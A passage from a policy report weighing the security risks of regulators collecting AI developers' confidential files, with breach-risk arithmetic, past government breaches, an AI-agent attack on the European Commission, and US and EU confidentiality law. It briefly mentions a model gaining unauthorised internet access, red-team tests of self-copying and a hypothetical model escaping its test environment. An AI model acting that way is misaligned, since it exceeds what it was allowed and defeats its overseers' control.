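| 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 0.9 points |
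| 10% | 100% | 100% | 90 points |

A regulator's copy raises the risk of loss most for careful developers. A company with a 1 per cent chance of loss becomes almost six times as likely to suffer one, while the risk barely changes for a company that already has a 60 per cent chance. A reporting rule could therefore undo much of the benefit of the most careful company's security spending. The last row shows the result if the government is certain to lose the file.

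The claim that attackers could not get the information elsewhere is a claim about *d*, which should include every route that avoids the regulator, such as a bribed employee, a careless supplier or a published paper. If the developer has published a test score on its website, *d* is 100 per cent and the regulator's copy adds no risk. An attacker skilled enough to break into a federal agency may also be able to break into the developer, which would raise *d*.

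But an intruder who broke into a developer would not necessarily find what the regulator has. The developer's security arrangements may be spread over many teams' notes and settings, and the intruder would have to find them and fit them together. To answer BIS's questions, the company would have to write up these arrangements in one place, perhaps for the first time, creating a clear summary that a thief could steal.

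More custodians raise the total further. If an auditor, a contractor and a second agency also hold the file, each with the same 5 per cent chance of loss as the regulator, the yearly chance of at least one loss rises to 26.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the developer alone. The risk also grows over time. Over five years, the chance of at least one loss is 41 per cent for the developer alone and 54 per cent for the developer and regulator together. A regulator that deletes its copy after one year avoids most of the risk that copy would add over the five years.

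These sums are correct only if the losses are independent. The developer and the regulator might use the same email provider, and one flaw could expose both. Suppose both lose the file in 3 per cent of years, compared with 0.5 per cent if the losses were independent. The chance of at least one loss falls to 12 per cent (10 + 5 − 3), of which the regulator's copy adds 2 percentage points. If the regulator lost the file only in years when the developer did too, its copy would not raise that chance.

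A breach at the regulator can also lead to a worse loss at the developer, the theft of the model weights. Suppose a thief has a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights, or 10 per cent after reading the developer's security description. If the regulator has a 5 per cent chance of leaking that description, the overall chance of losing the weights rises from 2 to 2.4 per cent. Even an increase this small could matter, because the weights may be worth far more than the description.

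Keeping many companies' files together can make losses rarer but larger without changing the average. For example, ten files could be kept in one shared store with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a breach that exposes everything, or in ten separate stores with a 5 per cent chance each. Both arrangements lose an average of half a file a year. The shared store has a 5 per cent chance of losing all ten files at once. If the separate stores are independent, the chance of losing all ten in a year is about one in ten trillion, but the chance of losing at least one is 40 per cent.

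The separate stores are worse if a thief needs only one file, because they are more likely to leak something. But if the files reveal more together than they do apart, the shared store is worse. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of files stolen, so that stealing one file does 1 unit of harm and stealing ten does 100. On average, the shared store then causes 5 units of harm a year and the separate stores cause about 0.7. The shared store's chance of a breach would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent to match the separate stores. That may be possible, since one store is cheaper to guard than ten, but it would also attract more attackers.

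If all ten separate stores run the same software, their failures are likely to be correlated. The average loss is still half a file a year, but the losses come in clusters. In the extreme case, all ten stores fail together, so separating the files has no benefit.

### The case for collecting

The harm calculated above must be weighed against what officials could do with the information. Whether an agency needs a database depends on its job. Brookings contrasts AI records with tax returns and driving licences, which governments must collect to do their work. If the government has a duty to prepare for dangerous AI capabilities, it also needs some way to find out about them.

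Suppose testers discover in March that a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, and the developer plans to release it in June. Officials told in March can warn the software's makers and give hospitals time to install fixes, but if they learn of it only in June, they start at the same time as the attackers. The voluntary order of June 2026 is meant to provide this kind of early warning. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, agencies would use their 30 days of access for a cybersecurity review.

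Anderljung and colleagues had made the general case in 2023. They list registration and reporting among three building blocks of regulation, alongside safety standards and ways to enforce them. One of their reasons is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power, but language models have gained some skills quite suddenly, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Another reason is that thieves can steal a model before its release, so a government that relies on launch announcements may not learn that a dangerous model exists until after the theft.

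BIS had narrower uses in mind. It wanted to know which models defence manufacturers could safely build into their products, whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate those models, and whether the country needed to invest in defences against their misuse. Its proposal mentions red-team tests covering biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events and a model's ability to copy itself.

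A quarterly schedule is slow for such purposes. A company that answered the bureau's questions on 15 May and found a dangerous ability the next day might not have to report it until 14 August, 30 days after the July notice. Two groups that commented on the rule wanted faster warnings. Palisade Research, which expects AI capabilities to keep improving rapidly, asked for notice within five days of any major improvement that poses an imminent security risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected dangerous abilities (Chaudhry, 2024, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*).

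A one-week reporting deadline might have alerted officials before the Hugging Face breach. If they had counted the unauthorised internet access of late May 2026 as an unexpected dangerous ability, OpenAI's report would have been due around 2 June, more than five weeks before the breach began. Officials might still have misread the report, and a single early signal is easier to recognise in hindsight, but they would have had time to ask questions.

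A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. The proposed rule gave BIS no power to stop a training run or delay a release. But the Commerce Department had other powers, and in June 2026 it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Officials can also share a warning or prepare for an attack without ordering a company to do anything. However, reporting can't help with an ability that the developer has missed, and Anderljung and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to test a general-purpose model for everything it might do.

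Like the risk from an extra copy, the benefit of mandatory reporting should be measured by what it adds, which is information officials would not otherwise have learned. Some companies publish test results and let government testers try their models before release, so a compulsory report may partly repeat what officials already have. A legal duty to report would add the most information where a company has something it would rather not disclose.

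Brookings also warns that heavy reporting duties could drive innovation abroad. BIS estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total for all the newly covered companies. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's time. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the cost would be trivial for companies that can afford training runs of this size, so the security risk is the more serious objection.

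The comments in favour of reporting asked for changes that would have increased that risk. Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive the raw data from red-team tests, because averages can hide rare but dangerous results. If a model refuses to help with a biological weapon 998 times out of 1,000, the average looks reassuring, but officials most need to know about the two failures. The raw data, however, would include the text of those two dangerous answers. Where companies could not share such data, he would have accepted the range and distribution of the results, which would tell officials that the failures occurred without giving a thief the text. He also wanted a register of large clusters and their individual chips, which would make the list of targets more detailed.

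Palisade Research proposed quarterly interviews with employees whom the US Bureau of Industry and Security would choose from a staff list. It also wanted companies to forecast when they or others would develop AI with dangerous abilities. A foreign intelligence service could use the list to decide whom to recruit, and use the forecasts to plan its own country's research. Palisade also asked for a confidential channel through which employees could report problems, partly because a company's official report might be misleading. A breach of that channel could identify the people who had used it.

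A final hypothetical calculation compares the risk and benefit in dollars. If losing a file would cost $200 million, raising the annual risk of loss by 4.5 percentage points would cost an average of $9 million a year. Collecting the file would be worthwhile if it gave officials a 1 per cent chance each year of preventing more than $900 million in damage. One serious cyberattack or outbreak could cost more than that, so a small chance of preventing it can justify collecting a fairly risky file.

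Each item's usefulness to officials should be weighed separately against the harm its theft could cause, because the most useful information is not always the most dangerous. A two-line notice that a model can now break into hospital systems gives officials most of the early warning they need but would be of limited use to a thief. The full record of how testers got the model to do it would be far more harmful if stolen, and officials could often begin preparing without it.

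## Past breaches of government bodies that held companies' secrets

Chemical plants in the United States once had to send their security plans to the government, much as the 2023 AI order required developers to describe how they protect model weights. In January 2024, an intruder broke into the system that stored the chemical plants' plans. Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a file collected under an AI reporting rule, so the chemical case and a few others like it are the best evidence of how well governments protect such secrets.

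### The chemical-security tool, 2024

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a website called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Any facility that held more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals had to complete an initial survey there. If officials judged the facility high-risk, its owner also submitted an assessment of its weaknesses, a plan for protecting it, and the names of people with access, whom the government checked for links to terrorism. Someone who read all these submissions would learn which facilities were worth attacking and how each one was protected.

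In its June 2024 notice to the companies, CISA said the intruder had got in between 23 and 26 January through one of the agency's remote-access devices, made by the software company Ivanti. On 10 January, Ivanti had disclosed two serious flaws in such devices, which attackers were already exploiting. CISA ordered federal agencies to apply a temporary fix on 19 January, four days before the intrusion began. Ivanti released its first permanent patches on 31 January.

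The intruder planted a web shell, a small program that accepts commands over the internet, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the tool offline. It found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the Ivanti device or copied any files. CISA had also encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach, which is more reassuring than a lack of evidence alone.

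Even so, CISA classed the breach as a major incident and about five months later told companies that someone might have seen their security plans. Companies could not change those plans as easily as a stolen password. CISA advised them to keep up their physical and digital protections.

The law behind the programme had expired on 28 July 2023, six months before the intrusion. CISA still held the plants' plans, though it could no longer enforce them. Any answers that the Commerce Department kept from its 2024 AI survey would be in the same position.

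CISA had never collected contact details for the people it checked for terrorist links, so it had to ask the plants to warn them. Not having those details limited what an intruder could steal, but it also slowed the warning.

### Unpublished company results, 2016

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which companies listed in the United States file their financial reports. Companies could send a test filing first to check the format, and some test filings contained real results that investors had not yet seen. In 2016, hackers got past EDGAR's login controls and copied these filings.

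According to the SEC's complaint of January 2019, traders used the stolen files before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016 and made at least $4.1 million. In one case described in the Justice Department's indictment, a company uploaded a test filing at 3.32 p.m. on 19 May, and the hackers copied it within six minutes. Between 3.42 and 3.59 a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares. The company announced its results at 4.02, and the group sold the shares over the next day for a profit of more than $270,000.

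The SEC needed to keep that filing secret for only half an hour. Release dates and licence decisions in an AI regulator's files would also be valuable only briefly, but an intruder who already had access to the files could use them before anyone noticed.

SEC staff found and patched the flaw in 2016 but treated it as a technical problem. The agency's leaders did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen files, and they told the public the following month. In 2019 the SEC changed the schedule for investment funds to report their holdings, partly so that it would hold less unpublished information at any one time.

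### Vaccine files, 2020

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) decides whether to recommend new medicines for sale in the EU. A company seeking approval gives the agency test results, manufacturing details and answers to officials' questions, so its file is similar to an application for an AI licence.

On 9 December 2020, twelve days before the EU approved its first Covid-19 vaccine, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. The intruders had read documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, and the agency later said they had also accessed documents from Moderna, a competitor. The EMA did not publicly name the attackers. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, citing people close to the investigation, reported that Russian hackers had captured the set-up details for a new user's two-step login and had access for more than a month.

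Some of the documents appeared online within weeks. *The BMJ*, a medical journal, reviewed leaked emails in which officials worried that only about 55 per cent of the RNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, was intact in early commercial batches, compared with 78 per cent in the batches used in trials. Pfizer's rivals could read about a manufacturing problem that the company had disclosed only because the regulator required it.

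The intruders also altered some of the emails before publishing them, which the EMA said could damage trust in vaccines. Intruders who breached an AI regulator could similarly mix genuine test results with false ones, for instance to make a competitor's model look dangerous. The regulator would then have to release the confidential originals to disprove the forgeries, or ask the public to take its word.

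### Export controls, official email and bank examinations

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that would have collected the AI reports, suffered a serious breach in 2006. The bureau decides on export licences, so it holds companies' descriptions of sensitive products and their prospective customers. *The Washington Post* reported that the bureau had to replace hundreds of computers and cut off its staff's normal internet access for more than a month. Officials traced the attack to servers in China and said that they had no evidence of stolen data. But in 2007 a department official told a congressional hearing that the department could not establish how long the intruders had been inside before their discovery in July 2006, which limits what it could know about what was taken.

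In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, who oversaw the bureau. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, found that they had broken into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, using a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they had logged in. The intrusion had begun by 15 May. The State Department, which lost about 60,000 emails, detected it a month later, and could do so because it had paid for detailed access records and written its own alert. The board blamed a series of mistakes by Microsoft and called the intrusion preventable. The Commerce Department could not have fixed the fault itself, because the key belonged to Microsoft, its supplier.

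Intruders also gained access to emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 11 February 2025 the OCC learned of unusual activity between an administrator's account and staff mailboxes, and it confirmed an intrusion the next day. In April it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading about 100 officials' emails since mid-2023 and had access to some 150,000 messages. If those dates are right, the breach went unnoticed for about 20 months.

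After the announcement, Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had stopped sending the OCC some information electronically. The banks had done nothing wrong and had a good reason to be less forthcoming. A breach can therefore weaken oversight, because the regulator then gets less information or gets it later.

In 2006 the intruders got into the bureau's ordinary office computers, and in 2023 and 2025 intruders read email. None of them needed to open a protected archive of companies' files. Officials discuss confidential reports with colleagues, attach extracts to emails and ask companies follow-up questions, so the contents of a well-guarded database may also leak from other places.

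The 2015 theft of background-check records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management is the best-known federal breach, but it is a weaker comparison because those records described individuals rather than companies.

### The attack on the European Commission, 2026

On 22 October 2026 the European Commission detected an attack on its systems. It confirmed the attack four days later but did not tell the public until 19 November, after Politico had reported it. The Commission includes the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against the companies that make the largest models.

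Most of the official account comes from that day's press briefing, which Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) covers at length. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, described a series of incidents in which someone had misused a publicly available AI tool. The Commission had taken several applications offline as a precaution and had since restored most of them. Regnier knew of no ransom demand. He declined to say who was responsible, which services they had targeted or whether the attack was over.

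TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*, which draws on Politico, reports that the attack affected systems including Sysper, which handles staff pay and leave, and MyPMO, which handles medical claims, and briefly disrupted translation services. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, says the disruption lasted more than ten days. The Commission's highest internal crisis body met urgently in early November, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*.

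The Commission's description of the losses has changed. On 19 November, Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a smaller one. On 23 November, the Commission said the attackers had taken personal data from the EU Academy, a website that offers courses on EU policy to outsiders. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) reports that the data included names and email addresses, but that Regnier did not say how many people were affected. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale* reports that the Commission posted a general notice on the site and did not write to users individually.

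Work on the systems continued into December. On the morning of 3 December, thousands of staff could not work for several hours, and some suspected that the Commission had shut down its private network to keep the hackers out. Regnier blamed overnight maintenance. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa also reported, in *Хиляди служители на ЕК не могат да работят*, that the Commission had only partly restored the applications it took down in the autumn.

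Nobody has officially named the attackers. Euronews' *China-backed hackers suspected behind EU Commission cyberattack* (2026) reports that the Commission suspects a China-backed group. The News International's *China-linked hackers suspected in major EU Commission cyberattack*, which retells the story, cites two sources who based the suspicion on the attack's sophistication and its use of a Chinese-made tool. The tool is weak evidence, because anyone could download it. The sources also said the attackers seemed to be testing how far into the network they could get. If so, the staff systems may have been a way in rather than the goal.

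#### What is known about AI Act files

No one has publicly reported that the attackers reached files held under the AI Act, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the Commission has not published a list of the systems it has cleared.

In late August 2026, the Commission sent AI developers binding questions about their security practices, according to Euractiv. It detected the attack about eight weeks later. By then it could have held some of the answers, along with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly volunteered.

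Some evidence suggests that the AI Act files were out of reach. TechCentral.ie's *Hunt for European Commission HR systems hackers continues* reports that the staff platforms are separate from the Commission's main document servers. The Commission said in an emailed statement that the attackers had targeted "individual systems" and that it was checking others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). But the attackers also reached the EU Academy, which isn't a staff platform. Separating groups of servers protects AI Act files only if the files, and the emails about them, stay off the servers that are breached.

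The four weeks of silence also matter to companies that supply information. Regnier defended the delay by saying that security measures work only if they stay out of public view. He said the Commission had told its data protection supervisor, its cybersecurity service and the affected departments. Euronews' *Commission staff angered by lack of communication on cyberattack* (2026) shows that employees wanted to hear more. A developer whose security description had been stolen would want to know within hours, so that it could change its defences before the thief used the description.

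#### The tool and CERT-EU's warning

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, identified the tool as ARTEX, according to Politico. ARTEX is a penetration-testing framework, software meant to help organisations find weaknesses in their own systems. An operator gives it a target and a goal, and AI agents divide up the search for a way in. It has no AI model of its own and relies on outside ones, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models (Shivam, 2026, *ARTEX explained*). A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 and withdrew the original on 8 October after reports of misuse, but copies continued to circulate.

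In early November CERT-EU warned that it had seen AI-driven activity against the EU bodies it protects, which "highly likely" involved ARTEX. It expected the tool's availability to make attacks faster, more frequent and more likely to succeed. The Commission had by then been investigating an attack on itself for about two weeks, but the warning did not mention it.

### The record of developers and their suppliers

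Developers and their suppliers lose secrets too. These cases come from court papers, company statements, security researchers and press reports.

| Company and period | What got out | How | How long it went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three newswire services, 2010–2015 | More than 100,000 unpublished press releases | Hackers broke into their servers | About five years |
| Microsoft, 2020–2023 | Backups of two employees' computers, with passwords and internal messages | AI researchers published a link that gave access to far more than intended | Nearly three years |
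| Google, 2022–2023 | Trade secrets about its AI chips and data centres | An engineer copied files to a personal account | About a year |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of how its AI systems work | A hacker entered an internal messaging system | Not public |
| Mistral, January 2024 | The weights of an older model | An employee of a customer with early access posted a copy | Not public |
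| Mixpanel, a supplier to OpenAI, November 2025 | Names and email addresses of OpenAI's business users | A hacker entered Mixpanel's systems | Not public |

The newswire and EDGAR cases are unusually easy to compare. Newswires distribute companies' announcements, so they hold unpublished results just as the SEC does, and US prosecutors charged one hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, in both cases. The SEC alleged that traders made more than $100 million from the newswire thefts, about 25 times the $4.1 million it alleged in the EDGAR case. The newswire scheme ran for much longer, so the difference does not prove that the SEC had better security. Still, the newswire thefts show that the thieves could have obtained much of the same information without breaching a government system.

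The Google case involved no hacking. In March 2024, the Justice Department charged the engineer, Linwei Ding, accusing him of copying files about the hardware and software of Google's supercomputing centres while he was dealing with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. A regulator's register of clusters would be a poor substitute for those files because it would contain much less technical detail.

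OpenAI told its employees about the messaging breach in April 2023 but did not tell the public, and *The New York Times* revealed it in July 2024. Its executives had reasoned that the hacker took no customer information and appeared to be a private individual. By contrast, federal law required CISA and the OCC to report their major incidents to Congress, and the notices became public. Agencies' breaches are therefore easier to count than developers', and a simple comparison of known cases will make governments look worse than they are.

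No one can fairly rank the two groups on this evidence, because the differences within each group are larger than any visible difference between them. CISA noticed its intruder within three days, while the OCC took about 20 months, and both the Microsoft link and the copying at Google lasted a year or more. In the Mistral and Mixpanel cases, though, the developer lost control through an outside organisation it had chosen to trust, and a reporting rule would also make developers rely on an outside organisation.

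### From a list of breaches to a rate

To estimate the chance that an AI regulator will lose a file, one would need to know how many agencies hold similar files, how long they have held them, and how many have lost any. Nobody appears to have collected these figures. The seven government cases above, leaving aside the personnel office, span two decades and two continents, but they are listed because something went wrong, so they don't show how often breaches happen.

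The White House budget office recorded about 32,000 security incidents at federal agencies in the 2023 fiscal year, of which agencies classed 11 as major. Since agencies run thousands of systems, these figures suggest that a serious breach of any one system is uncommon. But they are a limited guide to the risk for an AI regulator, whose files would probably attract more determined intruders than most of those systems do.

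The Commission has disclosed three attacks in 2026, which is a high rate for one institution. In January attackers exploited software from Ivanti, the company whose device let the intruder into CISA's chemical tool, and in March thieves took almost 92 gigabytes from the cloud systems behind the Europa.eu websites. The News International calls all three attacks China-linked, but Martin reports that officials have not connected them. No public account shows that any of the three exposed a company's regulatory file, and the Commission is not known to have lost any AI developer's secrets.

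The known cases also leave out breaches that nobody has found. Intruders in the OCC's systems went undetected for so long that a 2024 survey of bank regulators would have counted the OCC among those that had kept their information secure.

#### Weapons inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the best candidate for a body that has held companies' secrets for a long time without losing any. It has collected governments' declarations about chemical plants since 1997, and its inspectors visit commercial factories. Companies worried from the start about losing trade secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed annex on confidentiality. No theft of a company's declaration from the OPCW is publicly known.

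In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague and expelled them before their operation succeeded. Their parked car was full of equipment for breaking into wireless networks. In 2019 internal documents leaked from the OPCW's investigation of an attack in Douma, Syria, although these concerned a disputed finding and not a company's secrets.

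Even if the OPCW has had no losses in 29 years, that record can't show whether the yearly risk of a loss is 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. It is good evidence only against a yearly risk much above 10 per cent, because if the risk were 9.8 per cent, the chance of going 29 years without a loss would be 0.902²⁹, or about 5 per cent. The record also includes only losses that somebody noticed.

A loss of confidential documents can stay hidden for years, as one at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did. In 2012 hackers published contact details of nuclear experts from an old IAEA server, which the agency said it had already shut down. The agency's inspection records seemed unaffected. But in May 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA papers almost two decades earlier and used them to prepare its answers to inspectors. The report was based on documents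 that Israel had taken from an archive in Tehran. The agency itself concluded in 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed its confidential documents.

By 2015, one of the parties the IAEA inspected had stolen information from it, but people who cited the agency as an example of safe custody that year did not know this. A developer under investigation by an AI regulator might similarly want to know what officials suspected. The usual list of foreign spies and criminals leaves out developers with this motive.

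Governments have lost companies' confidential files, including bank examinations and vaccine applications, which are similar to security plans, so a regulator should treat the risk as real. But CISA's encrypted files and the OPCW's declarations are evidence against assuming that everything a government collects will be stolen. The yearly chance of loss used in the added-risk calculation is still a judgment about the particular regulator.

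### AI-driven attacks and the risk in 2026

Most of the older breaches happened without AI tools, so their frequency may be a poor guide to the future if AI has made attacks easier. There is good evidence that attackers now use AI widely. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations that included government agencies. In some intrusions, attackers gained a system administrator's powers less than three hours after first examining the target. CISA's staff took up to three days to notice the January 2024 intruder, which was fast compared with the other cases but would be slow against a three-hour intrusion.

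ARTEX has also spread widely. Shivam reports that Check Point Research, part of a security company, found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel, 1,608 of them open to the public internet in November. An analyst at the security firm SentinelOne told Martin that the important change was that such tools had become widely available, letting less skilled people find and exploit weaknesses more cheaply.

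TechCentral.ie cites Stanford research in which AI models' success rate on complex hacking tasks rose from 15 per cent in 2024 to 93 per cent in recent tests. CERT-EU says in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that openly available models are catching up with the best commercial ones, so developers' restrictions on their own products will keep out fewer attackers over time.

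None of this evidence measures how many more government systems attackers now break into. A control panel on the internet might belong to a criminal, a student or a company testing its own network, and its presence doesn't show that an attack succeeded. Check Point found several groups using ARTEX to make money, and such groups would usually prefer payment details to a description of how a developer stores its weights. A high score on a set of hacking tasks is weak evidence of how well a tool would do against a network that security staff are monitoring. In the Commission's case, the public evidence doesn't show whether the tool found a weakness that skilled people would have missed or one they would have found later.

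Defenders also use AI. CERT-EU has built an AI system that tests EU bodies' defences, and Antena 3 reports that CERT-EU and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, have spent recent months using AI to search EU systems for flaws. AI could give either attackers or defenders the advantage. An agency that fixes the flaws its tools find within a day might become safer, while one that takes months would have a longer list of known flaws and more people able to exploit them.

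Former officials and security experts have warned that old systems, contractors and agencies' own adoption of AI could expose US government networks to accidental breaches like the one at Hugging Face, in which no person chose the victim (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*). An AI regulator would probably run more AI tools than most agencies, and might connect some of them to the files it needs to analyse.

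The risk is likely to rise most for systems that can be reached from the internet. CERT-EU says that flaws in internet-facing software were the most damaging way into EU bodies for the second year in a row. Automated tools can search these systems day and night, and intruders entered both CISA's chemical tool and EDGAR through them. A public portal for AI incident reports would be exposed in the same way. AI helps less with attacks on a computer that has no internet connection, because the intruder still needs an insider, a careless visitor or physical access to the room.

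## Disclosure without a hack, and the confidentiality rules against it

A regulator could keep developers' files on computers with no internet connection and still lose control of them. The law may force officials to disclose a file, or officials may release one by mistake or leak it on purpose. Confidentiality laws deal mainly with these routes, and they block some much better than others.

### How files leave without an intruder

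Public-records laws let people ask for documents that a government holds, usually without giving a reason. The legal scholar Margaret Kwoka found in *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) that commercial requesters made most of the requests at several US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI developer's rivals would probably ask for its reports too.

Officials sometimes answer a request with the wrong documents. In 2014 someone asked the Department of Homeland Security about Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign against Google and other companies. The department sent about 840 pages on the Aurora Project, a government experiment that had shown how hackers could destroy an electricity generator. Some pages named facilities that might be vulnerable.

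A court can force an agency to release documents quickly. In 2021 a group of scientists and doctors asked the US Food and Drug Administration for the file behind its approval of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. The file ran to at least 329,000 pages, and the agency offered to release 500 a month, which would have taken about 55 years. In January 2022 a federal judge ordered it to release 55,000 a month. The agency could still black out trade secrets, but it had to check 110 times as many pages each month as it had proposed.

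Lawsuits also spread secrets because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Facebook had to give internal documents to Six4Three, an app company that was suing it, and a California court sealed them. In November 2018 a committee of the British House of Commons made Six4Three's founder hand over his copy while he was visiting London. The committee published about 250 pages the next month, protected by parliamentary privilege. Legislators who received an AI regulator's files could likewise publish them.

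A regulator's foreign partners could also leak information it shares with them. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, *The New York Times* published forensic photographs that British investigators had shared with US agencies. The Manchester police stopped sharing evidence for about a day, until they received new assurances. The photographs were police evidence rather than company files, but an AI regulator would have just as little control over a foreign agency's staff.

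Redactions can fail as well. When the Commerce Department's BIS invited comments on its AI reporting rule, it asked anyone with business secrets to scan a paper copy of the public version, warning that errors in digital redaction could let the public read the hidden text, according to the Federal Register. Scanned paper can also expose redacted text. In June 2023, a Sony document became public in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Microsoft with its secret figures crossed out in black marker. Readers could see through the ink on the scan and learned that one video game had cost $220 million to make.

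Some officials leak deliberately. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's financial-crime unit, and those reports must by law be kept secret. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior adviser in the unit, gave many of them to a BuzzFeed News journalist. In 2020 BuzzFeed and its partners published stories based on more than 2,100 such reports. In 2021 a judge sentenced Edwards to six months in prison. The banks had submitted the reports only because the law required it, as AI companies would with mandatory incident reports.

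Other officials take secrets to a new employer. In 2015 an official at the board that inspects US audit firms left to join KPMG, one of those firms. He took confidential material with him, and an employee still at the board later supplied more, so some KPMG staff knew which of their audits the inspectors would examine. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over staff cheating in training exams.

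People who understand frontier AI also change jobs often. The California report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues lists contributors who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives AI incident reports. Nobody has accused any of them of a leak, but a regulator that recruits from such a small field must expect some of its staff to later join companies whose competitors' files they have read.

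### United States: the Defense Production Act and the records law

In the United States, whether a journalist can get a developer's incident report from the authority depends partly on which law the authority used to collect it. In such a report, a developer might disclose that one of its models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in another company's software.

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act, which authorised the 2024 AI survey, gives the strongest federal protection. It covers information that the President deems confidential or that a company asks the government to keep confidential. Such information "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. Under the proposed AI rule, BIS would have treated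 everything companies submitted as confidential without their having to ask.

The journalist would apply under the Freedom of Information Act. Its third exemption covers material "specifically exempted from disclosure by statute", and section 705(d) appears to be such a statute, so BIS would probably refuse to release any of the report, without weighing the harm of release. The developer might never hear of the request, because a 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify a company when they may have to release its confidential commercial information, but not when they have already decided to withhold it. If the journalist sued, the agency would have to tell the developer.

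The President's exception is broad. Section 705(d) does not require a hearing, a published reason or a warning to the company, and its test is the interest of national defence, regardless of how much the company might lose. A President could use it to alert hospitals to a dangerous model, or to embarrass a developer that had fallen out with the White House. Section 705 will also expire unless Congress renews it, but a data centre's address may need protection for decades.

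Information collected in other ways, including anything agencies obtain through the unpublished review framework of 2026, needs a different exemption. The most likely is the fourth, which covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information qualifies at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner does not need to prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm.

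A description of how a developer guards its model weights would probably pass this test. An account of the model's escape is less certain to pass, because the information must itself be commercial. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial merely because its release would hurt a business. Agencies must also release any part of a document they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The journalist might therefore get two pages on how the model behaved, with the name of the flawed software blacked out.

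The records law has no general exemption for unclassified security information. Agencies used to withhold it under the exemption for internal personnel rules, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps of explosives stores. For nuclear sites, Congress passed *42 USC 2167*, which requires the nuclear regulator to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of licensees' detailed security measures and links that duty to the third exemption. A similar law for AI would protect security descriptions without treating them as trade secrets.

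Officials may not waive the fourth exemption at their own discretion, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes or operations "to any extent not authorized by law". Courts have read the Act as covering at least the same commercial information as the exemption. An offender can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be removed from their job.

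The Trade Secrets Act works best against a serving official who leaks. It applies to a person "being an officer or employee of the United States", which excludes state officials and most contractors and does not clearly cover former employees. Ordinary trade-secret law covers some of the remaining cases, because a developer can sue a former official who uses its secrets at a rival company. This would be hard to prove if the official took no documents and only remembered which training method had failed.

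None of these laws gives a developer much protection against disclosure by Congress. The exemptions in the records law do not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in congressional proceedings. In 2012 Representative Darrell Issa placed details of sealed wiretap applications in the *Congressional Record*.

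### European Union: Article 78 and public access to documents

The EU AI Act's *Article 78 Confidentiality* requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Authorities must also "request only data that is strictly necessary", take "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete data "as soon as it is no longer needed". These duties go further than section 705(d), which restricts disclosure but does not limit what officials collect or how long they keep it. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the article's wording unchanged.

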